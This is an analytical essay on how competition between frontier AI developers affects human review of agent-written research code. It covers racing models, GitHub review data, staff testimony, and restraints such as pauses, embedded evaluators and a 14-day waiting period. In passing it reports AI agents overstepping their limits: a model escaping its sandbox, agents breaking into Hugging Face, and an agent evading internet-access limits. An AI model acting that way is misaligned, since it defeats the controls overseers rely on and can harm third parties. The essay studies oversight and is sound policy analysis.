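where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. In the model this comes to 8.3% a month, measured as a reduction in cumulative hazard. For developers choosing together it is only r, or 0.25%. A delay can therefore be worth it many times over for the group without being worth it for any member.

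These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then sets κ so that the developers race at the assumed speed. We can use the model to work out how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether the real contest is that strong. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the prize would explain 44% of the difference between racing and coordination, instead of 65%.

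Relying on safety work alone may also have a drawback. In the model, when every developer has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the danger falls to 54%, but developers also race harder, raising the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. Human review could have the same side effect. A developer that trusts its review might feel safe enough to try riskier experiments, which would undo some of the review's benefit.

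Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because the two firms in their model can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed v, where 1 is the firms' top speed. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Let α be how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is.

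| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − v)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − v)α | Pacing, but not racing by both regardless of risk |

Pacing means going no faster than safety research. With v = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so either outcome is possible at the hazard of 0.9 that Fudenberg and Koh use in their example. By their formulas, two firms that are level each get a payoff of 0.40 if both pace and about 0.34 if both race. But a firm that starts slightly ahead and slows down for a while does about 1.5% worse than if it had raced from the start, if its rival never slows. As in the assurance game, both firms can want to slow down and still end up racing.

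Below the lower limit, racing is more profitable for both firms than pacing, so they don't face a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, they would face one if they chose only once. But if they choose repeatedly and can see each other's choices, they can sustain pacing because each knows that the other would respond if it sped up. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about repeated games, but warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single round.

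A developer's pace doesn't determine whether it keeps human judgment. A developer could go slowly without anyone reading its agents' code, or have people read every line and still race by using more chips. Fudenberg and Koh give reasons to think that developers could hold each other to a common speed, which would make careful review less of a disadvantage, but they don't show that developers would then do the review.

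### Rivals can't see a careful review

Suppose the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma choose again every month. Each keeps its steps until it discovers that the other has dropped them, and then drops its own permanently. Let d be how much a developer values next month's payoff compared with this month's, and k the number of months before its rival finds out. Cheating gives it 1 point a month instead of −1 until then, and −6 a month afterwards. Keeping the steps pays when

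d^k ≥ 2/7

If d is 0.9, the threat works as long as the rival finds out within eleven months. The developers may care less about the future, perhaps because they expect someone to win the race soon. If d is 0.8 as a result, the rival has to find out within five months. The threat has no effect if the rival never finds out.

It is particularly hard to detect that a developer has dropped judgment steps. A rival might notice that the developer's models are improving faster than before, but it can't easily tell whether the developer has stopped reading code, bought more chips or had a good idea. A false accusation could end the cooperation as surely as a true one. If there is a 5% chance of a false accusation each month, and the first one ends the cooperation, two honest developers would cooperate for only twenty months on average. Some forgiveness would help, as Askell and colleagues note, but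 a forgiving developer is easier to cheat.

Askell and colleagues also point out that when an agreement is unclear, there is no exact point at which a developer goes from keeping it to breaking it. Removing a gate is a definite event, but a developer could instead let the average review shrink from an afternoon to ten minutes over a year, and even its own managers might struggle to say when it broke the agreement.

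Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder. A firm that secretly races builds a lead before its rival can respond, and the lead grows with the time between developing a model and releasing it. If the hazard is between their two limits, pacing can break down once this time is long enough. They suggest that evaluators working inside a developer could shorten the time that progress stays hidden by reporting on models before release.

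OpenAI has promised to publish its progress on perplexity despite the competitive sensitivity, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Rivals would learn more about how capable its models are, but nothing about how carefully people check the research behind them. This could help developers agree on a pace, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model this kind of information makes a close race more dangerous. To support human judgment, a developer would need to reveal how good its reviews are, for example by publishing how many planted flaws the reviewers caught.

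### Competition inside a developer

Teams within a company can also compete with each other. Suppose two teams at one developer each want their change tested in the next large training run, which has room for only one. Both need two days to read their programs carefully. A team that skips the reading finishes first and gets the place in the run. If its program contains an error, the company loses a month, but much of that loss falls on the people who train and test the large model. The teams can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even when careful reading is clearly better for the company as a whole.

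Individual researchers face the same temptation. OpenAI has tracked the number of experiments run per researcher since January 2025, and Fortune reports that this number reached its highest level in mid-August 2026. Although OpenAI hasn't said that it rewards people for running more experiments, a researcher who spends an afternoon reading a colleague's program will look less productive by any count of experiments. Fortune also reports that a few users are comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly, so a careful researcher may work beside someone who appears to get far more done.

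The same report mentions that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours to help researchers, because agents now do much of that work. This probably saves everyone time, but it also removes a chance for someone from another team to ask why the mathematics texts appeared twice.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how oversight can weaken without anyone abolishing it. Shorter development cycles leave less time for review, which becomes procedural, and ethics teams can advise against a decision but can't change it. Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports of controversies. This evidence makes the account plausible but can't show that competition caused the changes. The paper is also more about ethical oversight than the review of experiments.

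A company has a large advantage over an industry in solving this problem, because a research director can require both teams to finish their reading before either gets the chips. Neither team then gains by skipping it. She can also have each team review the other's program, since a rival has a strong reason to look for mistakes. If she gives compute to the teams whose results others have reproduced, instead of those with the most results, careful work helps a team win compute. But she has to want the delay herself, and when an outside rival is about to release a model, she may be the one asking for the reading to go faster.

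### Customers, courts and staff

Outsiders can encourage careful research by rewarding it more or by penalizing developers who drop the steps. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising b from 2 to anything above 4 would make both developers keep the steps, as would a penalty of more than 2 points for dropping them.

Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also profit from speed, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure have made them pay for more of the harm from unsafe products. They think these pressures are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the people it could hurt aren't its customers. A court can't collect more than a company and its insurers can pay, so a company worth 10 points that risks causing 100 points of damage has little reason to worry about the last 90.

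Liability has an advantage over reputation because a court can examine a company's records after an accident, while customers see only its safety policy. If internal messages showed that a reviewer had approved the faulty program in a minute, the reviewer's signature might make the company look worse. But someone would first have to trace the harm to that program, possibly after the company had built several more models.

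Customers and recruits may reward the appearance of care rather than care itself. Suppose that in the example where keeping the steps is always better, 3 of the 5 points come from a good reputation and 2 from the errors people catch. A developer that switches to rubber-stamping keeps the 3 points and saves nearly all the time that review takes. The benefit of reading the code, b, is then only 2, so the developer is back in the prisoner's dilemma.

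Staff are harder to fool, because they know how long people spend on reviews. Askell and colleagues note that employees at technology companies have shown they care about the social effects of what they build. Researchers who threatened to leave over empty reviews could raise b a lot, especially if rivals wanted to hire them. But many of the same people highly value the speed agents give them, so it isn't obvious whether their influence would raise or lower b.

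### Which numbers would settle it

We know the most about c, but even it ranges from a few days to most of a year of lost progress. Some evidence suggests that people catch errors and choose better experiments, so b is probably above zero for many steps, but no frontier developer has published a measurement of it. Any values for g and l are close to guesses. Investors' reactions to a delay give one clue, and a developer could learn more by counting the customers it lost each time a rival released a better model first.

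The size of h is the most disputed. Developers can't run a controlled trial of an industry-wide disaster, and some of them think faster research would also reduce the danger. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. Even so, agents would have to do that research well enough for someone to trust the results.

We can't tell from public statements which game developers are playing. Pachocki, who hopes for voluntary slowdowns until there are common rules, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*). A developer in an assurance game would sincerely call for restraint, because it would slow down if it believed that others would. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could also sincerely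 want a rule that binds everyone, even though it would break a voluntary agreement.

To tell these apart, we would need to know whether a developer keeps its human steps when it is confident that its rivals are being careful. If it does, g is small enough for trust to work, and reliable information about rivals' reviews could be enough. If it doesn't, the developer would only learn from better information how much it could gain by cheating, and an agreement would also need penalties.

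## What has happened to human review so far

Frontier developers don't publish how often people read the code their agents write, or how long they spend reading it. The best figures come from public software projects, where anyone can see who reviewed a change and what they wrote. People there review about the same share of ordinary changes as they did in early 2024, but they write roughly half as many comments per line of code. The evidence from inside frontier developers is mostly testimony, some of it from people who say they have almost stopped reading code.

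### Reviews in public AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues gathered the public figures to support their proposal for comprehension audits. They examined 2,135 repositories (collections of code) belonging to 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The study covers all public repositories from 179 AI developers, but only those about AI from 45 broader organisations, such as Google and Microsoft. They compared the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes.

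The researchers looked for three traces of AI use: notes that tools such as Claude Code attach to a change, changes that came from an agent's own account, and branch names that begin with a tool's name. They found no traces in early 2024, but by spring 2026 about 17% of submitted changes had one. The true share must be higher, because some tools leave no trace. OpenAI's command-line version of Codex, for example, adds no label by default. Regular contributors with no trace of AI use submitted a median of 2.3 times as much code in spring 2026 as in early 2024, compared with 3 times for those with a trace. Many of the contributors with no trace were probably using AI too.

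For changes without detected AI use, the share formally reviewed within eight weeks by someone other than the author stayed at about 80%. The share was lower for AI-assisted changes in every month, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

That gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each project by its number of core contributors instead of counting every change equally. Suppose a project with 5 contributors merges 900 AI-assisted changes and reviews 60% of them, while a project with 45 contributors merges 100 and reviews 80%. Counting changes equally gives a review rate of 62%, but weighting by contributors gives 78%. The gap may therefore come from a few projects that merge a lot of AI-assisted code for their size and review a smaller share of it, rather than from reviewers in general being more lenient with such code.

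The table compares early 2024 with June 2026, leaving out 42 accounts that merged changes in bulk. The figures per change come from dividing the study's monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
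| Human comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Human review has become rarer for bulk accounts, those that merged at least 300 changes in some quarter. Their share of all merged changes rose from 5% to 15%, and the share of their changes that a person reviewed fell from 49% in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. Across all accounts, people reviewed 76% of merged changes in early 2024 and 68% in June 2026. Without the bulk accounts, the rate was 77% both times.

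This could be an early sign of what happens when one person runs many agents. But Bodkin and colleagues picked the accounts by volume alone and didn't classify the changes, so many may be routine updates that nobody needed to read. In the 332 projects that were active in every quarter, people still reviewed 44% of the bulk accounts' changes in June.

### Fewer comments on longer changes

Comments per thousand lines fell mostly because changes got longer. People left about a quarter fewer comments on each change they reviewed, while the typical change without detected AI use grew by about 65% on average. In total, people wrote about twice as many comments in spring 2026 as in early 2024, on more than four times as many lines. The rate also fell by about half or more in the 332 steadily active projects, so projects that joined the sample later don't explain the fall.

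Comments per line is an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer who carefully reads the reordering program from the mathematics example might leave one comment, about the duplicated texts. If an agent had written the same program in twice as many lines, her comment rate would be half as high, even if she understood it just as well. The line counts also include generated files and copied libraries, which reviewers often have good reason to skip.

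Reviewers may also have less to write. An AI reviewer can point out small problems before a person starts reviewing, and a person who finds a bigger one can tell an agent to fix it without posting a comment. The count also leaves out the summary a reviewer writes at the end.

However, reviewers could write many comments about names and formatting without checking whether the program does what it should. Only 20% to 26% of changes outside the bulk accounts had any human comment on a specific line. Approval without such a comment is therefore normal, and it doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on the change.

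The workload is another reason to think that attention has fallen. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the number of lines in reviewed changes rose about 4.4-fold, while the number of active contributors who were project members rose about 2.5-fold. If those people do most of the reviewing, each had on average nearly 1.8 times as many lines to review. The average line probably gets less attention than it used to, but the comment rate isn't enough to conclude that it gets half as much.

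It is also hard to say how much of this AI caused. The study has no data between April 2024 and September 2025. By October 2025 the comment rate on changes without detected AI use had fallen by 28%, although only 3% of submitted changes that quarter had a trace of AI. Either people were using far more AI than was detected, or something else had lowered the comment rate.

Human review of private research at a frontier developer could be better or worse than in public projects. Maintainers of public projects have a strong reason to check code because it comes from strangers, while colleagues may trust each other and settle problems in conversation. A developer can also pay for more reviewers and better automated tests, but its agents write a much larger share of the code. Many of the most important judgments in AI research, such as whether a result justifies a larger run, may never appear in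 a code review.

### What people inside the developers describe

Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the claude.ai bugs that its engineers missed, so it clearly adds something to their own checks. But it might do worse on research code than on a product like claude.ai. Anthropic also didn't say how many correct changes the reviewer would have flagged, so we can't tell how much of people's time it would waste.

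People may still review work that an AI also reviews. In June 2026, Anthropic described its engineers as directing and reviewing the code that Claude writes. It expected that people would eventually stop writing code and only review it.

Anthropic also found that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year earlier. It takes this as evidence that Claude's code works, which is probably largely right. But staff would also make fewer corrections if they looked less carefully. A researcher who doesn't notice the duplicated mathematics texts won't ask Claude to remove them, and the session may well count as a success.

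In July, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described Anthropic as relying less on people. He wrote in "Steps of AI Adoption" that "Anthropic is on step 3 and pushing toward 4". At step 3, a company guards against mistakes with automatic reviews and controls on what agents receive, and people manage only the exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands of them run at once, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Bodkin and colleagues, who quote Cherny, point out that neither step includes checking that anyone understands the work.

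Cherny is well placed to know how Anthropic writes software. But he also makes a product that becomes more attractive if customers believe this way of working succeeds, and his team may have gone further with it than the people who train models. In his steps, he describes how the work is organised but not how many changes a person still reads.

Anthropic's later figures don't show how closely people review Claude's work. In August, according to Bodkin and colleagues, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has similarly said that engineers approve the company's AI-generated code. People can give this kind of approval after reading nearly all of the output or very little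 of it.

In a "Personal Statement on AI Risk", Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote of barely looking at raw code and said that researchers and engineers throughout the work increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, similarly said that researchers have little choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first one produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

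If roon is right, the change at OpenAI was very recent and had little to do with anyone deciding that human review was worthless. But roon and Selsam are two people at one company, and Bodkin and colleagues, who quote them both, were looking for support for their audits. Selsam's report is good evidence that he rarely reads code himself, but weaker evidence about everyone else, because he doesn't say how he knows what they do. A researcher can also understand an experiment by studying its design and results without reading all its code, though that would be risky if an agent had written the only description of both.

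### OpenAI's case that people still supervise

OpenAI's November report on agents is more reassuring. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, says the report warned that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes. Infobae reports that some researchers complained of "AI slop" that someone has to review closely before scaling it up. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that staff still think they are better than agents at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

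These researchers evidently think review is necessary, but people often skip things they think are necessary. OpenAI's September finding is better evidence because it describes what people did. They had stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. But Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can intervene without understanding the code. For example, someone might see a program crash and tell the agent to try again.

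The elevenfold rise in agent work since May also makes close supervision difficult. The typical OpenAI researcher's agents worked about 4 hours a day in May and 46 in October. If the researcher spent two hours a day checking on them, each hour of agent work would have got 30 minutes of checking in May and less than 3 in October. Some of that work, such as watching a training run for hours, needs hardly any checking. But more than a tenth of researchers were running at least 16 agents at once by mid-October, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and it is hard to see how they could closely supervise that many.

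OpenAI also reported that the workweeks its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Udinmwen attributes the growth to hiring and to moving people from other work. The growth was especially fast for OpenAI, which linked it partly to the July incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

People who could have been making models more capable were working on safety instead, which is evidence against the idea that competition makes developers cut everything that doesn't speed up research. It isn't evidence that the review of ordinary experiments improved, because safety and alignment work includes research that also needs checking. A developer could hire many more safety researchers while the rest of its staff read less and less code.

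### Competition, better models or convenience

If people are reading less, competition is only one possible reason. Agents may have become good enough that careful reading finds few mistakes, or people may prefer not to read long programs they didn't write, especially when recent ones were fine.

The public projects suggest that review can decline without a race between frontier developers. Review comments per line fell across a large group of projects, most of which aren't trying to build the most capable model. The comparison is far from clean, since the group includes well-funded AI companies with rivals of their own. But some people have stopped reviewing even without a rival. Bodkin and colleagues cite autoresearch, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which agents improve a small training program on a single chip and nobody reviews the intermediate steps.

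Convenience also seems to matter inside Anthropic. One employee described how colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, which created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Claude is faster and creates no debt, so people ask it instead. This change could have happened without competition from OpenAI. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers at OpenAI would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

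Better models are surely part of the explanation. Anthropic says many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026. If so, reading every line is less useful than it was. But benchmark scores don't yet justify less careful review. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the tasks agents can reliably handle in real work are much shorter than forecast. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied, though researchers may have been handing over messier tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

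These explanations are hard to separate because each can cause the others. A developer in a hurry gives its researchers more agents, the agents produce more than anyone can read, and a researcher who has approved a hundred sound changes stops expecting to find a bad one. She may then skip reading the changes even when she has time.

Developers already have records that would help show whether competition reduces human review. OpenAI and Anthropic analyse transcripts of researchers' sessions with agents to measure how well the agents perform. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using such transcripts to measure how often and how long people inspect the output, how much they question the agent, and whether they correct its documentation. If competition is the main reason people inspect less, inspections should get shorter when a rival releases a model or a deadline approaches, mostly for work that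 holds up the next experiment, and lengthen again when the pressure eases.

OpenAI's pause in September is a weak test because people tend to be more careful after an incident, whether or not they have more time. The release of a better agent would be more informative, particularly if some teams got it a few weeks before others. If those teams read less of its output and no more errors got through, they were probably right to relax. If more errors got through, they cut back their reading further than the agent's improvement justified.

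A developer could test whether reviewers skip checks for convenience or for lack of time by telling a random half of them that they might have to explain any change they approve, without giving them longer to review it. In a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify an automated system's output. If the accountable reviewers caught more planted flaws and finished just as quickly, the others had been skipping checks they had time to make. If they caught more but took twice as long, the developer would have to decide whether to give reviewers that time while its rivals kept working.

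## How voluntary restraint has held under competition

Frontier developers have publicly promised very little about how carefully their staff will read what agents write. OpenAI came closest in June 2026, when Altman and Pachocki wrote in a post that "a key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that the company's goal in October 2025 had been a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The June post instead expected AI systems to do a significant fraction of the research "in tandem" with people, but this was a forecast and did not require OpenAI to give anything up.

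Developers have made other promises that could slow them down or expose their secrets, and they have sometimes slowed down without promising to. These cases are the closest evidence we have on whether a developer would keep doing careful review when a rival doesn't.

### Promises to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the protections the company needs as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, whatever other developers were doing. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

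The change fits Anthropic's argument in June that a pause by one company mainly affects who is in front. That is a reasonable argument against stopping for a year while careless rivals catch up, but a developer can make this argument at almost any time, and Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant. The new condition also gives the least protection in a close race, when a leader has the most reason to cut corners.

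Version 3.0 relies partly on a public list of safety goals with deadlines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal, set in February, was to build an internal method for getting past Anthropic's own chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to find at least as many serious weaknesses as all the outsiders in the company's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic says it achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. The archive keeps the original wording, so anyone can see whether Anthropic made a goal easier. But Anthropic could meet this goal without holding back any model, so its success is weak evidence about promises that slow research.

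Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends companies that revise their safety policies. He compares early safety commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. He would rather critics ask how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the open questions than complain that the first version lacked rigour. His argument makes sense for rules about how to test a model, since everyone is still learning how to do that. It is weaker for a promise to stop, because staff and rivals need to be able to rely on that promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient.

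OpenAI had made its safeguard requirements depend on what its rivals do ten months before Anthropic did. Its Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards that its most dangerous models need. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

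The public announcement is the most valuable of these conditions, because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used the provision. But if three developers had such a provision and a fourth released a dangerous model with no safeguards, all three could relax their requirements, although none would have gone first. This threat might deter the fourth developer, but only if it cared how careful the others were.

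These written policies have been a poor guide to what the companies did next. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. Anthropic began this restraint, one of those that most set it back against competitors, the same month it dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI, which had reserved the right to relax its requirements, stopped some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026.

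### OpenAI's pauses

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. In this later phase of training, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that the company used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted that run on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week later.

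Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at an OpenAI staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers. Siddiqui notes that the companies might struggle to agree. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported, and within days OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without an agreement with its rivals.

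OpenAI did not quantify what it later called the "real competitive cost" of this pause, which may have been lower than usual. Earlier that month, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was using up its computing capacity, so a bigger lead was worth less to it. If it could use some of its idle training chips to serve customers, the pause even brought in a little money.

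The pause also didn't stop OpenAI from competing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, about eight weeks later. Either the pause was fairly short or OpenAI had already done much of the work on that model.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose agents have broken into other people's systems has to worry about what the next break-in would do to its customers, its staff and its legal position. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's allegations that there had been 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and that the company put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims, but the lawsuit shows that such incidents can lead to expensive litigation. A pause under this kind of pressure doesn't show that OpenAI would accept the same delay to have people read ordinary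 research code.

One of OpenAI's new practices does resemble a human gate. The company writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman justified this in a September post, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, saying that older safety policies had focused on releasing finished models and that developers now needed to make development itself safe. He acknowledged that this slows the company down, but wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

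Someone now has to argue that a large training run is safe before it starts, which can reveal in time that nobody understands the training recipe. How much human judgment this preserves depends on who writes the argument and how closely anyone questions it. An AI agent could draft a convincing argument in minutes and a busy manager could approve it as quickly.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

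On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day, and both men promised "employee-like" access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted permanent evaluators who would check that a company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products.

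Evaluators who sit with a team could learn a lot about human judgment in research, even if nobody asked them to study it. After several months, they would probably notice if reviewers were approving each program in a minute.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November study of Anthropic's research speed, which limited how useful the access was to everyone else. METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what was left out.

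On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said they would get some of the resources its own researchers have, including source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved versions of partly trained models and conversations with the staff responsible. METR would study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

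Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of the pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

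Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. It also quotes a footnote in which OpenAI says that METR's work will be "less expansive" than the assessment METR proposed in October. Mother Jones isn't neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these complaints concern terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

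OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that OpenAI has let in credible people to do valuable work when nobody was forcing it to, but hasn't done what Altman promised. Under Apollo's terms, as he describes them, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. They can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish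 it some other way.

Suppose a researcher told Apollo that he had approved the reordering program in the mathematics example without reading it. Apollo would then need OpenAI's confirmation, or records showing how briefly he had the program open. If OpenAI refused to confirm his account, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. That would be better than silence, but the public might never learn what the researcher had said. Evidence of rubber-stamping is also more likely to appear in a casual message to a colleague than in a safety document, so losing access to Slack hinders an assessment of human review more than a test of a model's behaviour.

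Protecting trade secrets seems to be the main reason evaluators' access shrank. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, which makes full access expensive and annoying. He thinks this has limited what both Anthropic and OpenAI are offering. Competition makes the problem worse, because the evidence an evaluator most needs is often what a rival most wants. METR now works with both companies, so each has to trust it not to pass ideas to the other.

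Giving outside evaluators more access wouldn't guarantee that a person examined the evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and another outside researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Evaluators sent to check whether people still understand the research can, like the researchers themselves, end up with more material than they can read.

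### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced two further restraints in Amodei's second essay on pacing. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he thinks developers should slow down enough to build AI safely. He describes Anthropic's measures, which the company hopes "to formalize over time", as first steps towards the legislation he wants.

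The larger measure was to delay pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January.

The delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that the company moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and that more than 100 others will follow.

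A developer whose human steps made it 10% slower would lose slightly less than six weeks in a year. So if the delay really set Anthropic back by six weeks, the company was willing to give up about as much time as a year of fairly demanding human review might take.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining may have delayed the finished model by less than six weeks, because the training recipe or the chips might not have been ready in November anyway. Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue. The writer still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, and false statements to investors carry legal risk.

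Anthropic's rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Google says the last of its four ranks first on an index of coding agents. But Google and OpenAI must have trained these models earlier, so the releases don't show whether either company slowed its next training run in response. Anthropic kept selling new models too, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Only later did it pause general releases of new frontier models while it improved its ability to detect misuse.

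### How the 14-day waiting period works

Under Anthropic's other measure, each time it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the rule experimental and said Anthropic might lengthen the delay. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

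The rule doesn't stop research for 14 days, because older models can carry on with the work. Suppose the new model would make capability research s times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of w days, the company does work that would have taken w/s days with the new model, so it loses

w × (1 − 1/s)

days. If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait sets the company back by a little over two days. If it makes research twice as fast, the wait sets the company back by seven. The waiting period therefore costs little while each model is only a modest improvement, and costs more as models become better at AI research.

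The 14-day wait would have its main effect if models could build their successors by themselves. If a model could do so in a day, there could be a chain of 365 models in a year without the wait, each built by the last. With the wait, each model would take 15 days, so there could be only about 24. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

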